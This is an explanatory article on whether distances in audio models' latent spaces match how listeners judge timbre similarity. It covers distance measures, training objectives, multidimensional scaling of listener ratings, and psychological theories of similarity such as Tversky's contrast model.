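# Do the internal spaces of audio models match how people hear similarity, and does a mismatch matter?

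## What is being compared, and why timbre is a good test

A neural network that processes audio converts each sound into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers treat an embedding as a point in space, just as two numbers can mark a spot on a sheet of paper, although embeddings in working models have tens or hundreds of numbers. The space of embeddings that a model has learned is its latent space. Engineers often treat distance in this space as a measure of similarity, using it to find similar samples in a library or to judge how closely a synthetic voice resembles the person it copies.

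Those distances may or may not match how different the sounds seem to people. Psychologists have been collecting the evidence needed to check this since the 1970s, mostly for other reasons. They study timbre by playing listeners pairs of instrument notes and asking how different the two notes sound.

### Timbre

Timbre is what lets a listener tell two sounds apart when pitch, loudness and duration are the same. A violin and a flute playing the same note equally loudly for one second differ in timbre. *The Present, Past, and Future of Timbre Research* (Siedenburg, Saitis and McAdams, 2019) traces this way of defining it to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, and notes that the American National Standards Institute still uses a similar definition. It also quotes the psychologist Albert Bregman, who called timbre "an ill-defined wastebasket category" because it is defined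 only by what it is not.

*The Timbre Perception Test (TPT)* points out that pitch depends mainly on frequency and loudness mainly on intensity. Anyone can therefore order tones from low to high, or from soft to loud, and check the order with a measuring device. Timbre can't be ordered on a single scale like this because it covers several qualities. McAdams (2019), in *The Perceptual Representation of Timbre*, lists brightness (a muted trumpet against a mellow horn), roughness (a growling tenor saxophone), sharpness of attack (a plucked violin against the slow onset of a clarinet) and hollowness, among others. Two notes can be equally bright but have different attacks.

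Timbre is also a property of hearing. It depends on the sound wave but, as Siedenburg and his co-authors insist, it exists in the listener's mind and not in the audio signal. So listeners have to judge whether a model has placed two sounds the right distance apart, because no measurement of the waveform can settle it.

### Two kinds of distance

Distance in a latent space is usually either Euclidean or cosine. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin to the points, so it ignores the arrows' lengths. Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*, computed both when they compared a range of audio models with listeners' ratings.

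Which sound counts as nearest depends on the distance measure and on how the axes are scaled. If three sounds have the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (1, 1), C is nearer to A by Euclidean distance, but B is nearer by cosine distance because it lies in the same direction as A. Stretching the second axis by a factor of four moves C to (1, 4) and leaves A and B in place, so B becomes nearer by Euclidean distance too.

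| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Euclidean, stretched | Cosine, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.29 | 4 | 0.76 |

After the stretch, B is nearer to A by either measure. Only some ways of training a model would prevent such a stretch.

### Where the distances come from

Training adjusts a network's internal settings to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does a task. This arranges the embeddings in whatever way helps with the task. Most of the audio models that researchers have compared with listeners were trained on one of three kinds of task.

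One is reconstruction. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses a sound into an embedding, and a decoder turns a point in latent space back into a sound. The loss is the difference between the original sound and the reconstructed one. In *SAGE*, Brigante, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) present a recent autoencoder for music that stores one number for every 64 samples of the recording. They state that the quality of the reconstruction does not show how the latent space is organized. The example above shows why. If A, B and C were embeddings in an autoencoder, someone could stretch the second axis by four and have the decoder begin by dividing the second number by four. The outputs and the loss would stay the same, but the distances would change.

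*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves a version of this for linear models. Under one common training penalty, any separate rescaling of the latent dimensions gives an equally good solution but changes the cosine similarities. In an extreme case, one rescaling makes the cosine similarity between every pair of different items zero. A different penalty makes the similarities unique, but the paper leaves open whether they are good ones.

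Working autoencoders do have some constraints of this sort. The SAGE model includes a penalty that pulls embeddings toward a standard bell curve, but its designers kept the penalty light to avoid losing detail in the sound. *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) explains that such a penalty crowds points together near the origin, and that the usual training objectives stretch some regions of the space and compress others. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) compared models trained repeatedly on the same images of digits or faces. Straight-line distances between the same items varied markedly more from one run to the next than distances measured through the decoder's output.

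*On the Geometry of Music Bandwidth Extension in Latent Spaces* (2026) points to autoencoders whose latent spaces reflect timbre relations as people hear them. But a reconstruction loss alone does not guarantee this. In at least one well-known case, which Tian and colleagues describe, the designers achieved it by adding listeners' ratings to the training.

Matching sounds to text is another task. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the method in *CLAP* (2022), with 128,000 pairs of recordings and descriptions, and the name now covers a family of models. One encoder embeds the sound, another embeds the text, and training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) sets out the standard loss. For one sound in a batch it amounts to

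−log [ exp(s₀/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where s₀ is the cosine similarity between the sound and its own description, the sⱼ are its similarities to all the descriptions in the batch, its own included, and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The training adds the same expression with sound and text exchanged, and averages over the batch.

No term in this loss compares one sound with another. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) argue that training the equivalent models for images still constrains the distances between images. They disagree with researchers who inferred from the lack of such a term that these distances are unconstrained. Each image has a similarity to every text, and in a space of d dimensions, its similarities to d texts that point in independent directions fix its position,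 much as distances to a few landmarks fix a location on a map. These positions determine the distances between images. The algebra does not depend on what the encoder takes in, so it should hold for sound too. The stretching problem also mostly goes away here, since it cannot arise when training holds all embeddings at the same length and compares them by angle, as *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) shows.

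The distances in a text-matching model follow from descriptions, which leave a lot out. If a dark clarinet note and a shrill one both have the caption "a clarinet plays a note", nothing in the loss pushes them apart. Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025) observe in *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* that qualities such as warm or raspy are under-represented in the text that accompanies training recordings, while the models are good at content such as saxophone solos and footsteps. However, *Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* (2026) argues that language carries the same cultural categories that shape people's judgments of likeness, so text may bring a model closer to listeners. That argument concerns whole pieces of music, where genre and instrumentation matter a lot, and is weaker for two single notes.

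The remaining task is prediction, either of labels or of the settings that produced a sound. A network trained to name instruments only has to put every oboe on the oboe side of a boundary. Its loss doesn't directly depend on whether oboes lie closer to clarinets than to pianos. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the same network to tell speakers apart using different losses, then compared its cosine similarities with listeners' ratings of how alike two different speakers sound. Two of the losses produced the same error rate in verifying speakers, 1.47%, but their rank correlations with the listeners' ratings were 0.11 and 0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones.

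Synthesizer settings look more promising as a training target because changing them changes the timbre. Tian and colleagues generated 500,000 sounds with the software synthesizer Vital and trained a network to recover ten settings from each, including the basic waveshape and the parameters that control how a note starts and fades. They varied the pitch at random and did not train the network to predict it. But the loss measures errors in the settings, and equal changes to a setting may not sound equally large. As training went on, the embedding just before the network's output matched listeners' similarity judgments less closely.

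### Comparing a model with listeners

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Here the two systems are a model and a group of listeners, and the question is whether the sounds that are close together in the model are the ones listeners hear as alike. We can't read listeners' internal representations directly, so we compare pairs of sounds instead. One table holds the model's distance for every pair, another holds the listeners' average rating for every pair, and an alignment score summarizes how well the tables agree.

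Timbre suits this comparison better than most things people hear. Two songs differ in tempo, words, key and genre, and a single similarity rating mixes all of these together. Experimenters who study timbre usually equalize pitch, loudness and duration, and play the notes over headphones or a single speaker so that the sounds don't differ in location. The listener then rates each pair on a scale, such as from 1 (identical or very similar) to 9 (very different). McAdams considers it an advantage that the experimenter never has to name a quality, since words like "bright" mean different things to different people. A procedure called multidimensional scaling can then build a map of the sounds from the ratings alone.

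Tian and colleagues assembled 21 sets of ratings from studies published between 1977 and 2020, with 334 sounds and 2,614 rated pairs. This is tiny by machine learning standards. The largest collection of image judgments that they mention has 4.7 million. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sounds, so no set has more than 24 sounds, and listeners never compared sounds from different sets. The collection is too small to train a large network, so it can serve purely as a test. The controls are good, though two sets mix several pitches and durations vary somewhat in others. Most of the raters had some musical background, and most of the instruments are Western.

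Another advantage of timbre, which matters for generative models, is that experimenters can make sounds that lie between familiar ones and play them to people. In 1978 John Grey and John Gordon took four pairs of instrument tones and swapped the spectral envelopes, the overall pattern of strong and weak frequencies, within each pair. A trumpet, for example, swapped envelopes with a muted trombone. When listeners rated the altered set, the members of each pair traded places along the dimension of the map that corresponds to brightness. Several later sets in the collection also contain hybrids. Ratings can therefore show how listeners hear in-between sounds, as well as how far apart they place the originals.

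### What a mismatch could affect

A mismatch with human listeners isn't necessarily harmful. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work by Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths on learning from a few examples, in which highly aligned and highly misaligned models both learned from less data than models in the middle. How well a space matches human hearing is therefore a separate question from what the match predicts, which may depend on how the model is used.

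A musician might mark three sounds as "woody" and ask a program for more. If the program picks the sounds with the nearest embeddings, it will return the wrong ones when closeness in its latent space doesn't match similarity to a listener. Deng and colleagues studied a related failure, in which the concept comes from a word rather than from example sounds. They compared four text-matching models with the ratings that 34 musically trained listeners gave to 61 instruments on 16 descriptive terms. The best model's correlation with the listeners' ratings averaged only 0.117 across the terms.

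A generative model can also fail at interpolation, in which its decoder turns a point between two sounds' embeddings into a new sound. Interpolating between a flute and a cello should produce a morph, a single sound that listeners hear as lying between the two, but the result may be both instruments playing at once or a noise that resembles neither. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) gives a geometric reason for concern, which is that the shortest path through a decoder's possible outputs is generally not a straight line in latent space. This kind of failure depends on the decoder as well as on the distances between embeddings, so a space could rank every pair of sounds exactly as listeners do and still decode badly in between. A CLAP model on its own has no decoder, so it cannot fail this way.

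A mismatch also matters when developers evaluate generated audio. Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers commonly score the audio by its distance from real audio in some model's latent space. If those distances don't match how listeners hear similarity, the wrong system can score best. Developers of synthetic speech tend to choose the scoring model that verifies speakers most accurately. Across 35 combinations of network and loss, Chen and colleagues found almost no relation between verification error and agreement with listeners (a rank correlation of 0.07). They had only about two ratings per pair of recordings, but the ratings covered nearly 17,000 pairs of different speakers.

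Music has the same difficulty. Brigante and colleagues compared their autoencoder with a larger one, SAME-L, using a standard score that measures how far the embeddings of reconstructed recordings, as a group, are from those of the originals. Lower scores are better. On one collection of professionally produced songs, their model scored better than SAME-L when the embeddings came from a music model called MERT (0.205 against 0.265), but worse when they came from PANN, a network trained on sound labels (1.438 against 1.277). In a listening test on other commercial music, the two autoencoders were statistically indistinguishable.

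## How listeners' ratings become a map of timbre

Eighteen sounds make 153 pairs, and a table of 153 average ratings is hard to read. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns the table into a map called a timbre space, where the distance between two sounds represents how dissimilar listeners judged them to be. Much of what psychologists believe about the structure of timbre comes from these maps. But a map also depends on how many dimensions the researcher chooses and what they count as a good fit.

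### Collecting the ratings

McAdams, Winsberg and colleagues (1995), in *Perceptual scaling of synthesized musical timbres*, recruited 98 listeners, far more than usual. They used 18 sounds from a digital synthesizer. Twelve imitated familiar instruments such as the trumpet, guitar and piano, and the other six were hybrids such as the "vibrone", a cross between a vibraphone and a trombone.

All the sounds had the same pitch, the E flat above middle C (about 311 Hz). Two of the researchers adjusted the sounds by ear until they seemed equally loud and equally long. Measured durations still ranged from 495 to 1,096 milliseconds, because the sounds start and fade in different ways, and peak levels ranged from 53 to 72 decibels. A network tested on these sounds receives the waveform, so it may pick up differences in length or level that the experimenters had removed for human ears.

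Each listener heard all 18 sounds to get a sense of the range, practised on 15 pairs, and then rated every pair once on a scale from 1 to 9. N sounds make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 18 sounds make 153. The session took 30 to 45 minutes. Some experimenters play each pair in both orders and average the two ratings, which hides any effect of order. *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre* (Siedenburg, Jones-Mollerup and McAdams, 2016) reports an effect of order in some comparisons between recorded and artificially transformed tones.

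McAdams and colleagues then correlated each listener's 153 ratings with everyone else's and dropped ten people whose ratings did not agree with the rest. One, a music student, had probably used the scale backwards. The other nine were nonmusicians, and a separate map of their ratings had only one shared dimension, which corresponded to brightness. The published map therefore describes the 88 people whose ratings were reasonably consistent with each other's.

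### Fitting the map

The basic MDS procedure, which Joseph Kruskal published in 1964, starts with the sounds at provisional positions and moves them until the distances fit the ratings as well as possible. Kruskal's measure of misfit is called stress:

S = √[ Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between sounds i and j on the map, d̂ᵢⱼ is the target distance derived from the ratings, and both sums run over all pairs. A stress of zero means a perfect fit.

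Suppose listeners rate sounds A and B as 3 apart, B and C as 4 apart, and A and C as 5 apart. On a flat map, the three sounds form a right-angled triangle with these sides, so the stress is zero. On a line with B in the middle, the distance from A to C must equal the sum of the other two distances. That sum would be 7, but listeners rated A and C as 5 apart. The placement with the smallest squared error has distances of 2.33, 3.33 and 5.67. Each differs from its rating by 0.67, and the stress is √(1.33/48.67), or about 0.17.

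This calculation uses the numerical values of the ratings. Kruskal's procedure also has a looser, nonmetric form that uses only their order. The d̂ᵢⱼ are then the numbers that come closest to the map distances while keeping the pairs in the order of their ratings. In the example the line now fits perfectly, because 2.33, 3.33 and 5.67 are in the same order as 3, 4 and 5. Order alone constrains a map of three sounds very little, but it constrains a map of 18 sounds much more tightly because 153 distances have to be in the right order at once. The same ratings can give very different stress values under the two forms, so a stress value is hard to interpret unless you know which form produced it.

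Stress depends only on the distances between points, so rotating the map does not change it. The axes of a basic MDS map are therefore arbitrary, and an analyst who wants one of them to represent brightness must rotate the map to align that axis with brightness. The axes of a latent space are also arbitrary if only Euclidean or cosine distance matters. Even if the distances match listeners' ratings perfectly, no single number in an embedding has to correspond to a quality that people hear.

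### Listener classes and specificities

Listeners may hear the same qualities but weigh them differently. In a 1977 study of instrument tones, the psychologist John Grey used a version of MDS that accounts for this by giving each listener a weight for each dimension. The weights also fix the direction of the axes, because they stretch the map along those axes, and stretching it in other directions would change the distances differently.

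Separate weights for 88 people would add hundreds of numbers to estimate. McAdams and colleagues used a method called CLASCAL, which sorts listeners into a few classes and estimates one set of weights for each. They extended it with a further term, so that the distance between sounds i and j for class c is

dᵢⱼ꜀ = √[ Σₖ w꜀ₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² + v꜀ (sᵢ + sⱼ) ]

where xᵢₖ is the position of sound i on dimension k, and w꜀ₖ is the weight that the class gives to that dimension. The new term contains sᵢ, the specificity of sound i, and v꜀, the weight that the class gives to specificities in general. A specificity is distance peculiar to one sound. It adds the same amount to that sound's squared distance from every other sound, as if the sound had a private axis on which all the others sat at zero.

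The imitation clarinet and trombone show how much specificities can matter. On the three dimensions of the published map, they are at (−2.4, 1.9, 0.5) and (−2.4, 1.7, −1.2), only 1.7 apart. But their specificities are 6.4 and 2.1, which add 8.5 to the squared distance. With every weight set to its average of 1, the full distance is √(2.9 + 8.5), or about 3.4, which is twice the distance on the map.

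McAdams and colleagues listened informally for what might set apart the sounds with high specificities. The clarinet had a hollow tone, the harpsichord ended with a clunk, and the vibrone had a wobbly double attack, but they heard nothing remarkable in the trumpet, which had a specificity of 2.7. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the high values either, since the piano had one of the highest and the "obochord", a cross between an oboe and a harpsichord, had a value of zero.

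An embedding with hundreds of numbers can easily include private axes like these. A test that compared a network only with the map's shared dimensions could therefore penalize it for placing the clarinet far from the trombone, even though listeners also place them far apart.

The analysis found five classes of listeners. Two of them, containing about half the listeners, weighted everything fairly evenly. Of the other three, one relied mainly on how abruptly a sound starts and on specificities, and another on brightness and on changes in the spectrum during the note. The imitation harp and harpsichord start about equally abruptly but differ greatly in brightness. The formula gives a distance between them of roughly 4 for the class that relied on attacks and 5.4 for the class that relied on brightness. Average ratings blend these ways of listening, so a network that matches the average perfectly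 may not match any individual listener very well.

Musical training did not clearly predict which class a person belonged to, but the professionals' ratings were more consistent than the nonmusicians'. Their variance around the distances of a model fitted to the professionals alone was 2.75, compared with 3.53 for the nonmusicians.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

Adding a dimension can't make the best fit worse, because placing every sound at zero on the new axis leaves the old map unchanged. Analysts therefore need a rule for when to stop adding dimensions. A traditional rule is to plot stress against the number of dimensions and look for an elbow, the point after which stress falls only slowly. Patil, Pressnitzer and colleagues (2012), in *Music in Our Ears*, applied nonmetric MDS to ratings of 11 instruments and found the elbow at two dimensions, with a stress of 0.081. But McAdams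 and colleagues warn that the elbow is generally hard to locate in real data.

Their alternative was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a model for its complexity:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L is the likelihood of the ratings under the model, k is the number of parameters that the analyst can adjust, and n is the number of ratings, here 88 × 153. Lower values are better. These are some of the results for the five-class models:

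| Model | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions | 68 | 43,738 |
| 5 dimensions | 110 | 42,799 |
| 6 dimensions | 131 | 42,716 |
| 7 dimensions | 152 | 43,324 |
| 3 dimensions with specificities | 90 | 42,835 |
| No map, only average ratings for each class | 770 | 46,653 |

The model with the best BIC has six dimensions and no specificities, but McAdams and colleagues chose a model with three dimensions and specificities. They described its BIC as close to the best and found its axes easier to interpret. Each axis correlated with just one acoustic measurement, whereas in the six-dimensional map one measurement often correlated with several axes.

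That choice is reasonable for someone who wants to understand timbre, but it means the number three came partly from a preference for tidy explanations. The 119-point gap in BIC is large, since a gap of ten is usually considered strong evidence. But BIC assumes that the errors in a listener's 153 ratings are independent, which is doubtful, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the gap. AIC, a related criterion that penalizes extra parameters less, favoured having no map at all. McAdams and colleagues took this as a sign that the data were noisy.

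The same thing happened in Lakatos (2000), *A common perceptual space for harmonic and percussive timbres*. For a mixed set of orchestral and percussion sounds, Lakatos reported a two-dimensional map with specificities, which had a BIC of −6,783. His results also include a six-dimensional map without specificities, with a lower BIC of −6,841.

### What the maps have in common

Once they have a map, researchers measure the sounds and correlate the measurements with positions along each axis. Three measurements come up repeatedly. Log attack time is the logarithm of the time a sound takes to rise from its start to its peak. Spectral flux is the amount by which the spectrum changes during the sound. The spectral centroid is the average frequency of the sound's components, weighted by their amplitudes:

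centroid = Σ fₖAₖ / Σ Aₖ

If a sound has components at 300, 600 and 900 Hz with amplitudes of 3, 2 and 1, its centroid is 500 Hz. Reversing the amplitudes moves the centroid to 700 Hz and makes the sound brighter.

The table gives the strength of the correlation between each measurement and the axis that matches it best. It leaves out the signs, which are arbitrary because an axis can point either way.

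| Study | Sounds | Listeners analysed | Dimensions | Attack time | Centroid | Other axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (1977) | 16 blown and bowed tones | musicians | 3 | described in words only | 0.94 | spectral change, described in words only |
| McAdams and colleagues | 18 synthesized tones | 88 | 3, with specificities | 0.94 | 0.94 | spectral flux, 0.54 |
| Lakatos, orchestral | 17 recordings | 33 | 2, with specificities | 0.62 | 0.92 | none |
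| Lakatos, percussion | 18 recordings | 33 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | no acoustic match |
| Lakatos, mixed | 20 of the above | 33 | 2, with specificities | 0.75 | 0.75 | none |
| Patil and colleagues | 11 recorded instruments | 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.62 | none |

Brightness is the most secure of these findings. It appears with both synthesized and recorded sounds, and with instruments as different as a flute and castanets. Grey and Gordon's experiment, in which they swapped spectral envelopes between tones, supports it with more than correlation. The 0.94 figure for Grey's map comes from that later work.

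The evidence for attack time is more complicated. Grey's third axis concerned the faint, noisy components at the start of a tone, not just how quickly the tone rises. In the 1995 experiment, the attack axis also correlated at 0.82 with how long a sound stayed within 3 decibels of its peak. Plucked and struck sounds start abruptly and fade at once, whereas a player can sustain a blown or bowed sound, so the axis may largely separate these two kinds of instrument. Lakatos found a nearly empty gap between the two kinds on his orchestral map. A high correlation with attack time could therefore arise even if listeners mostly noticed whether a sound was plucked or sustained and paid little attention to finer differences. But attack time still correlated with an axis in his percussion set, where most of the sounds were struck.

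The importance of the attack also depends on which sounds are in the set. McAdams and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment by Lage Wedin and Gunnar Goude, who collected ratings of wind and bowed-string tones with and without their attacks. The average ratings for the two versions correlated at 0.92. When every sound in a set is sustained, removing the attacks changes the ratings only slightly.

Researchers agree much less about the dimensions beyond brightness and attack. The clearest comparison is between the 1995 experiment and one that Carol Krumhansl published in 1989, because her 21 sounds included all 18 of the later ones. Her nine listeners were professional musicians. The two maps' attack axes had a correlation of 0.98 and their brightness axes 0.95, but the remaining axes did not match. Krumhansl's had a correlation of 0.85 with spectral irregularity, meaning how jagged the pattern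 of strong and weak harmonics is. The third axis of the 1995 map had a correlation of only 0.13 with irregularity. Its correlation with spectral flux was higher, at 0.54, but this accounts for only 29% of the variation along the axis.

In 2013 Elliott and colleagues found five dimensions for sustained orchestral tones, using cross-validation, which tests a map on ratings left out of the fitting. A separate analysis of verbal descriptions also gave five. Most of the dimensions corresponded to joint patterns across frequency and time, such as particular parts of the spectrum pulsing at particular rates. Measurements of the spectrum alone or of loudness over time alone would miss these. However, measurements of the joint patterns predicted the ratings about as well as a collection of simpler measurements did.

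A dimension can only show up if the sounds vary along it enough to stand out from the noise in the ratings, so I don't think these results reveal a true number of dimensions. Patil and colleagues point out that MDS finds the most noticeable differences within a set of sounds and may miss others that matter for recognizing sounds outside it. Lakatos notes that MDS produces the simplest map it can, so a small number of sounds will tend to yield few dimensions. He also mentions that, as students of computer music know, sounds synthesized to vary only along the usual dimensions tend to seem artificial and hollow.

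The number of dimensions therefore shouldn't be used to test a neural network. A network with hundreds of dimensions may still produce distances that match listeners' ratings, and having only three doesn't guarantee a match. Comparing the network's distances directly with the ratings works for any number of dimensions. Thoret and colleagues did this when they re-analysed 17 sets of timbre ratings.

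The distances between sounds seem fairly stable when the rest of the set changes. McAdams reports a later re-analysis of Lakatos's data that tested this with ten orchestral and ten percussion sounds, which had appeared both in their own sets and in the mixed set. Except for one percussion instrument, the sounds in each group kept their relations to each other in the mixed set. However, the re-analysis changed the number of dimensions for the mixed set to three by adding spectral density.

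Timbre maps can also predict judgments that weren't used to make them. For example, the positions on a map predict, to some extent, whether listeners will judge the change from one timbre to another to be similar to the change between two other timbres.

### The limits of ratings as test data

The most obvious problem is the number of pairs listeners would have to rate. The sounds in Tian and colleagues' collection form 55,611 pairs, and the collection has ratings for only 4.7% of them. At the pace of the 1995 experiment, one person would need more than 180 hours to rate every pair.

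McAdams explains that Elliott and colleagues had each listener rate only some of the pairs, then combined the results. This makes larger sets practical, but the total number of pairs stays the same, and there is less information about how any one person hears the whole set.

The existing ratings come from a narrow range of situations. Nearly all the experimenters kept pitch constant within a set. Patil and colleagues used three pitches, but only one in each block of trials, and then averaged the ratings across pitches. We can't tell from such data whether a network is right to place a low clarinet note closer to a high clarinet note than to a low oboe note, although a musician searching a sample library might well care about that. Siddiq, Reuter and colleagues (2018) object to treating one note as representative of an instrument, because every instrument can produce a broad range of timbres.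 By their argument, a point labelled "trumpet" on one of these maps represents a single trumpet note at one pitch and loudness.

Most of the instruments are from Western orchestras. *The Timbre Perception Test (TPT)* calls this a serious limitation for assessing listeners in general, because familiarity with orchestral music varies and many people who listen closely to timbre, such as disc jockeys and sound engineers, work with electronic sounds. Cultural experience may also change which qualities people attend to. McAdams and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which Sandra Serafini played Javanese gamelan sounds to two groups of Western musicians, one that had played gamelan for at least two years and one that had no experience of it. The groups rated single notes similarly, but when they heard melodies, the gamelan players relied more on the attack, while the others gave equal weight to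 the attack and to the level of the sound as it rang on.

Relying on musicians is probably less of a problem than it looks. Grey and Krumhansl used only musicians, but Lakatos tested 18 professionals and 16 people with little or no training and found no systematic difference in how they weighted the dimensions. This and the 1995 results suggest that training mostly makes ratings more consistent. But the 1995 analysis had already excluded nine nonmusicians whose ratings didn't fit, and Lakatos gave his nonmusicians an extra hour of practice.

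A timbre map also has no rule for placing a new sound, because MDS assigns positions only to the sounds that listeners rated. To add a bagpipe to the 1995 map, someone would have to play it to listeners alongside the sounds already there. Measuring its attack time and spectral centroid would give a rough position on two axes, but these measurements explain little of the third axis and give no specificity. Specificities made up about three quarters of the squared distance between the clarinet and trombone. A neural network can embed any recording. If its distances agree with listeners' ratings for sounds that people have compared, those distances could serve as estimates for the far larger number of sounds they haven't.

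## Where human similarity stops behaving like distance

Timbre maps and latent spaces both represent similarity as distance. Distances obey certain rules that listeners' judgments can break. When that happens, no arrangement of points can reproduce the listeners' ratings exactly. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often this happens. For timbre, some of the best evidence comes from musicians who compared recorded instruments with strange sounds assembled from parts of those recordings.

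### The rules

A measure of distance d is called a metric if it obeys these rules for any points a, b and c:

- **Zero to itself:** d(a, a) = 0, and no distance is negative.
- **Symmetry:** d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- **The triangle inequality:** d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c), so a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

Mathematicians also require different points to be more than zero apart. Euclidean distance meets all these conditions. Cosine distance is symmetric but breaks the triangle inequality. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1, but each is 0.29 from (1, 1), and those two distances add up to only 0.59. Asymmetric ratings therefore count against both measures, while ratings that violate the triangle inequality would count against Euclidean distance but not necessarily against cosine distance.

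Asymmetry is also easier to establish than a violation of the triangle inequality, which can depend on where the scale puts its zero. Suppose listeners use a scale on which 1 means identical, and they rate A and B as 3, B and C as 3, and A and C as 6. These ratings just satisfy the triangle inequality. Subtracting 1 from each, so that identical sounds get zero, gives 2, 2 and 5, which violate it. But if listeners rate a pair 6 in one order and 5 in the other, shifting or stretching the scale won't make the two ratings equal.

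### Features against dimensions

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned all three rules. His case against symmetry included an experiment in which two groups of 77 students rated 21 pairs of countries. One group rated how similar the first country was to the second, and the other group saw the countries in reverse order. Ratings were higher on average when students compared a less prominent country to a more prominent one, such as North Korea to China. He questioned the triangle inequality by arguing that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common.

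That example is an intuition, but Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*. They assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard. Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, so if A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C should be at least 0.64. They recruited 431 people online to rate pairs drawn from sets of three, such as razor, knife and fork, and found violations of this limit. The test treats ratings on a nine-point scale as exact measures of similarity between 0 and 1, which is a strong assumption.

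Tversky proposed replacing points in a space with lists of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b. The first term covers the features they share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β are weights. If people focus on a, the object they are asked about, α is larger than β, and the order of comparison matters.

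For example, suppose the features of a block letter are its straight lines. F has three, and E has the same three plus one more. If each line counts as 1, and θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. In an experiment with letters flashed for about a thousandth of a second, people compared a changing letter with a fixed standard. They mistook the two for the same letter 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the changing letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the changing letter contained the standard.

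The contrast model is symmetric when α equals β, which Tversky expected when people judge how similar two things are to each other, or when the two objects are equally prominent. The specificities in the 1995 timbre map resemble distinctive features because each belongs to only one sound, but they add the same distance in both directions, so they can't produce an asymmetry.

Shepard, one of the inventors of multidimensional scaling, still represented similarity as distance in a space but allowed different kinds of distance. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 1994) distinguishes integral dimensions, which people tend to perceive as a whole, from separable ones, which they can attend to individually. Euclidean distance suits integral dimensions, while city-block distance, which adds the differences along each dimension, works better for separable ones. Two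 objects that differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another are 5 apart in Euclidean distance and 7 apart in city-block distance.

Even 7 may be too small in some cases. In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati argue that when objects differ on two separable dimensions, people judge them further apart than the sum of the two separate differences. Their test materials included house plants, parallelograms and schematic faces.

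Shepard also extended the theory to objects made of discrete features, defining the distance between two objects as the total weight of the features on which they differ. This is the contrast model with θ set to zero and α and β equal, so the two theories overlap considerably. They still differ on asymmetry and on whether shared features increase similarity. Other psychologists have since tried to unite them in a single statistical theory of how people generalize from examples. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that this theory unifies generalization but leaves the notion of psychological similarity as mixed as before.

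Tones and colours are standard examples of what suits a spatial model, whereas Tversky thought features suited faces, countries and personalities better. Timbre has some of both, since a note's brightness varies by degree but the note either comes from a harp or doesn't. The instructions given to listeners can also affect which distance measure fits best. Siedenburg and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Melara, Marks and Lesko asked one group to judge overall impressions and another to attend to each dimension separately. Euclidean distance best fitted the first group's ratings and city-block distance the second's, even for tones that differed in pitch and loudness, a classic case of integral dimensions.

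### Sounds made from two instruments

None of the earlier timbre studies that Siedenburg and colleagues reviewed had tested symmetry or reported telling listeners to judge the quality of the sound and ignore which instrument made it. Listeners may judge both, and the two are hard to separate with ordinary instruments because instruments that work in similar ways usually sound similar. The researchers therefore set out to make sounds that had no obvious source but varied about as much acoustically as real instruments do.

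They started with 14 recordings of single notes, all at 311 Hz and half a second long, from instruments such as the trumpet, marimba and plucked cello. To make a chimera, they split two sounds into 24 frequency bands, roughly as the ear does. Within each band, a sound consists of rapid vibrations whose strength rises and falls more slowly. They kept the rapid vibrations of one sound and imposed on them the slower rise and fall of the other. They also used a plain electronic tone and six scrambled sounds, each made by taking six bands from each of four recordings. These 21 sounds allowed 441 combinations, from which the researchers chose 70.

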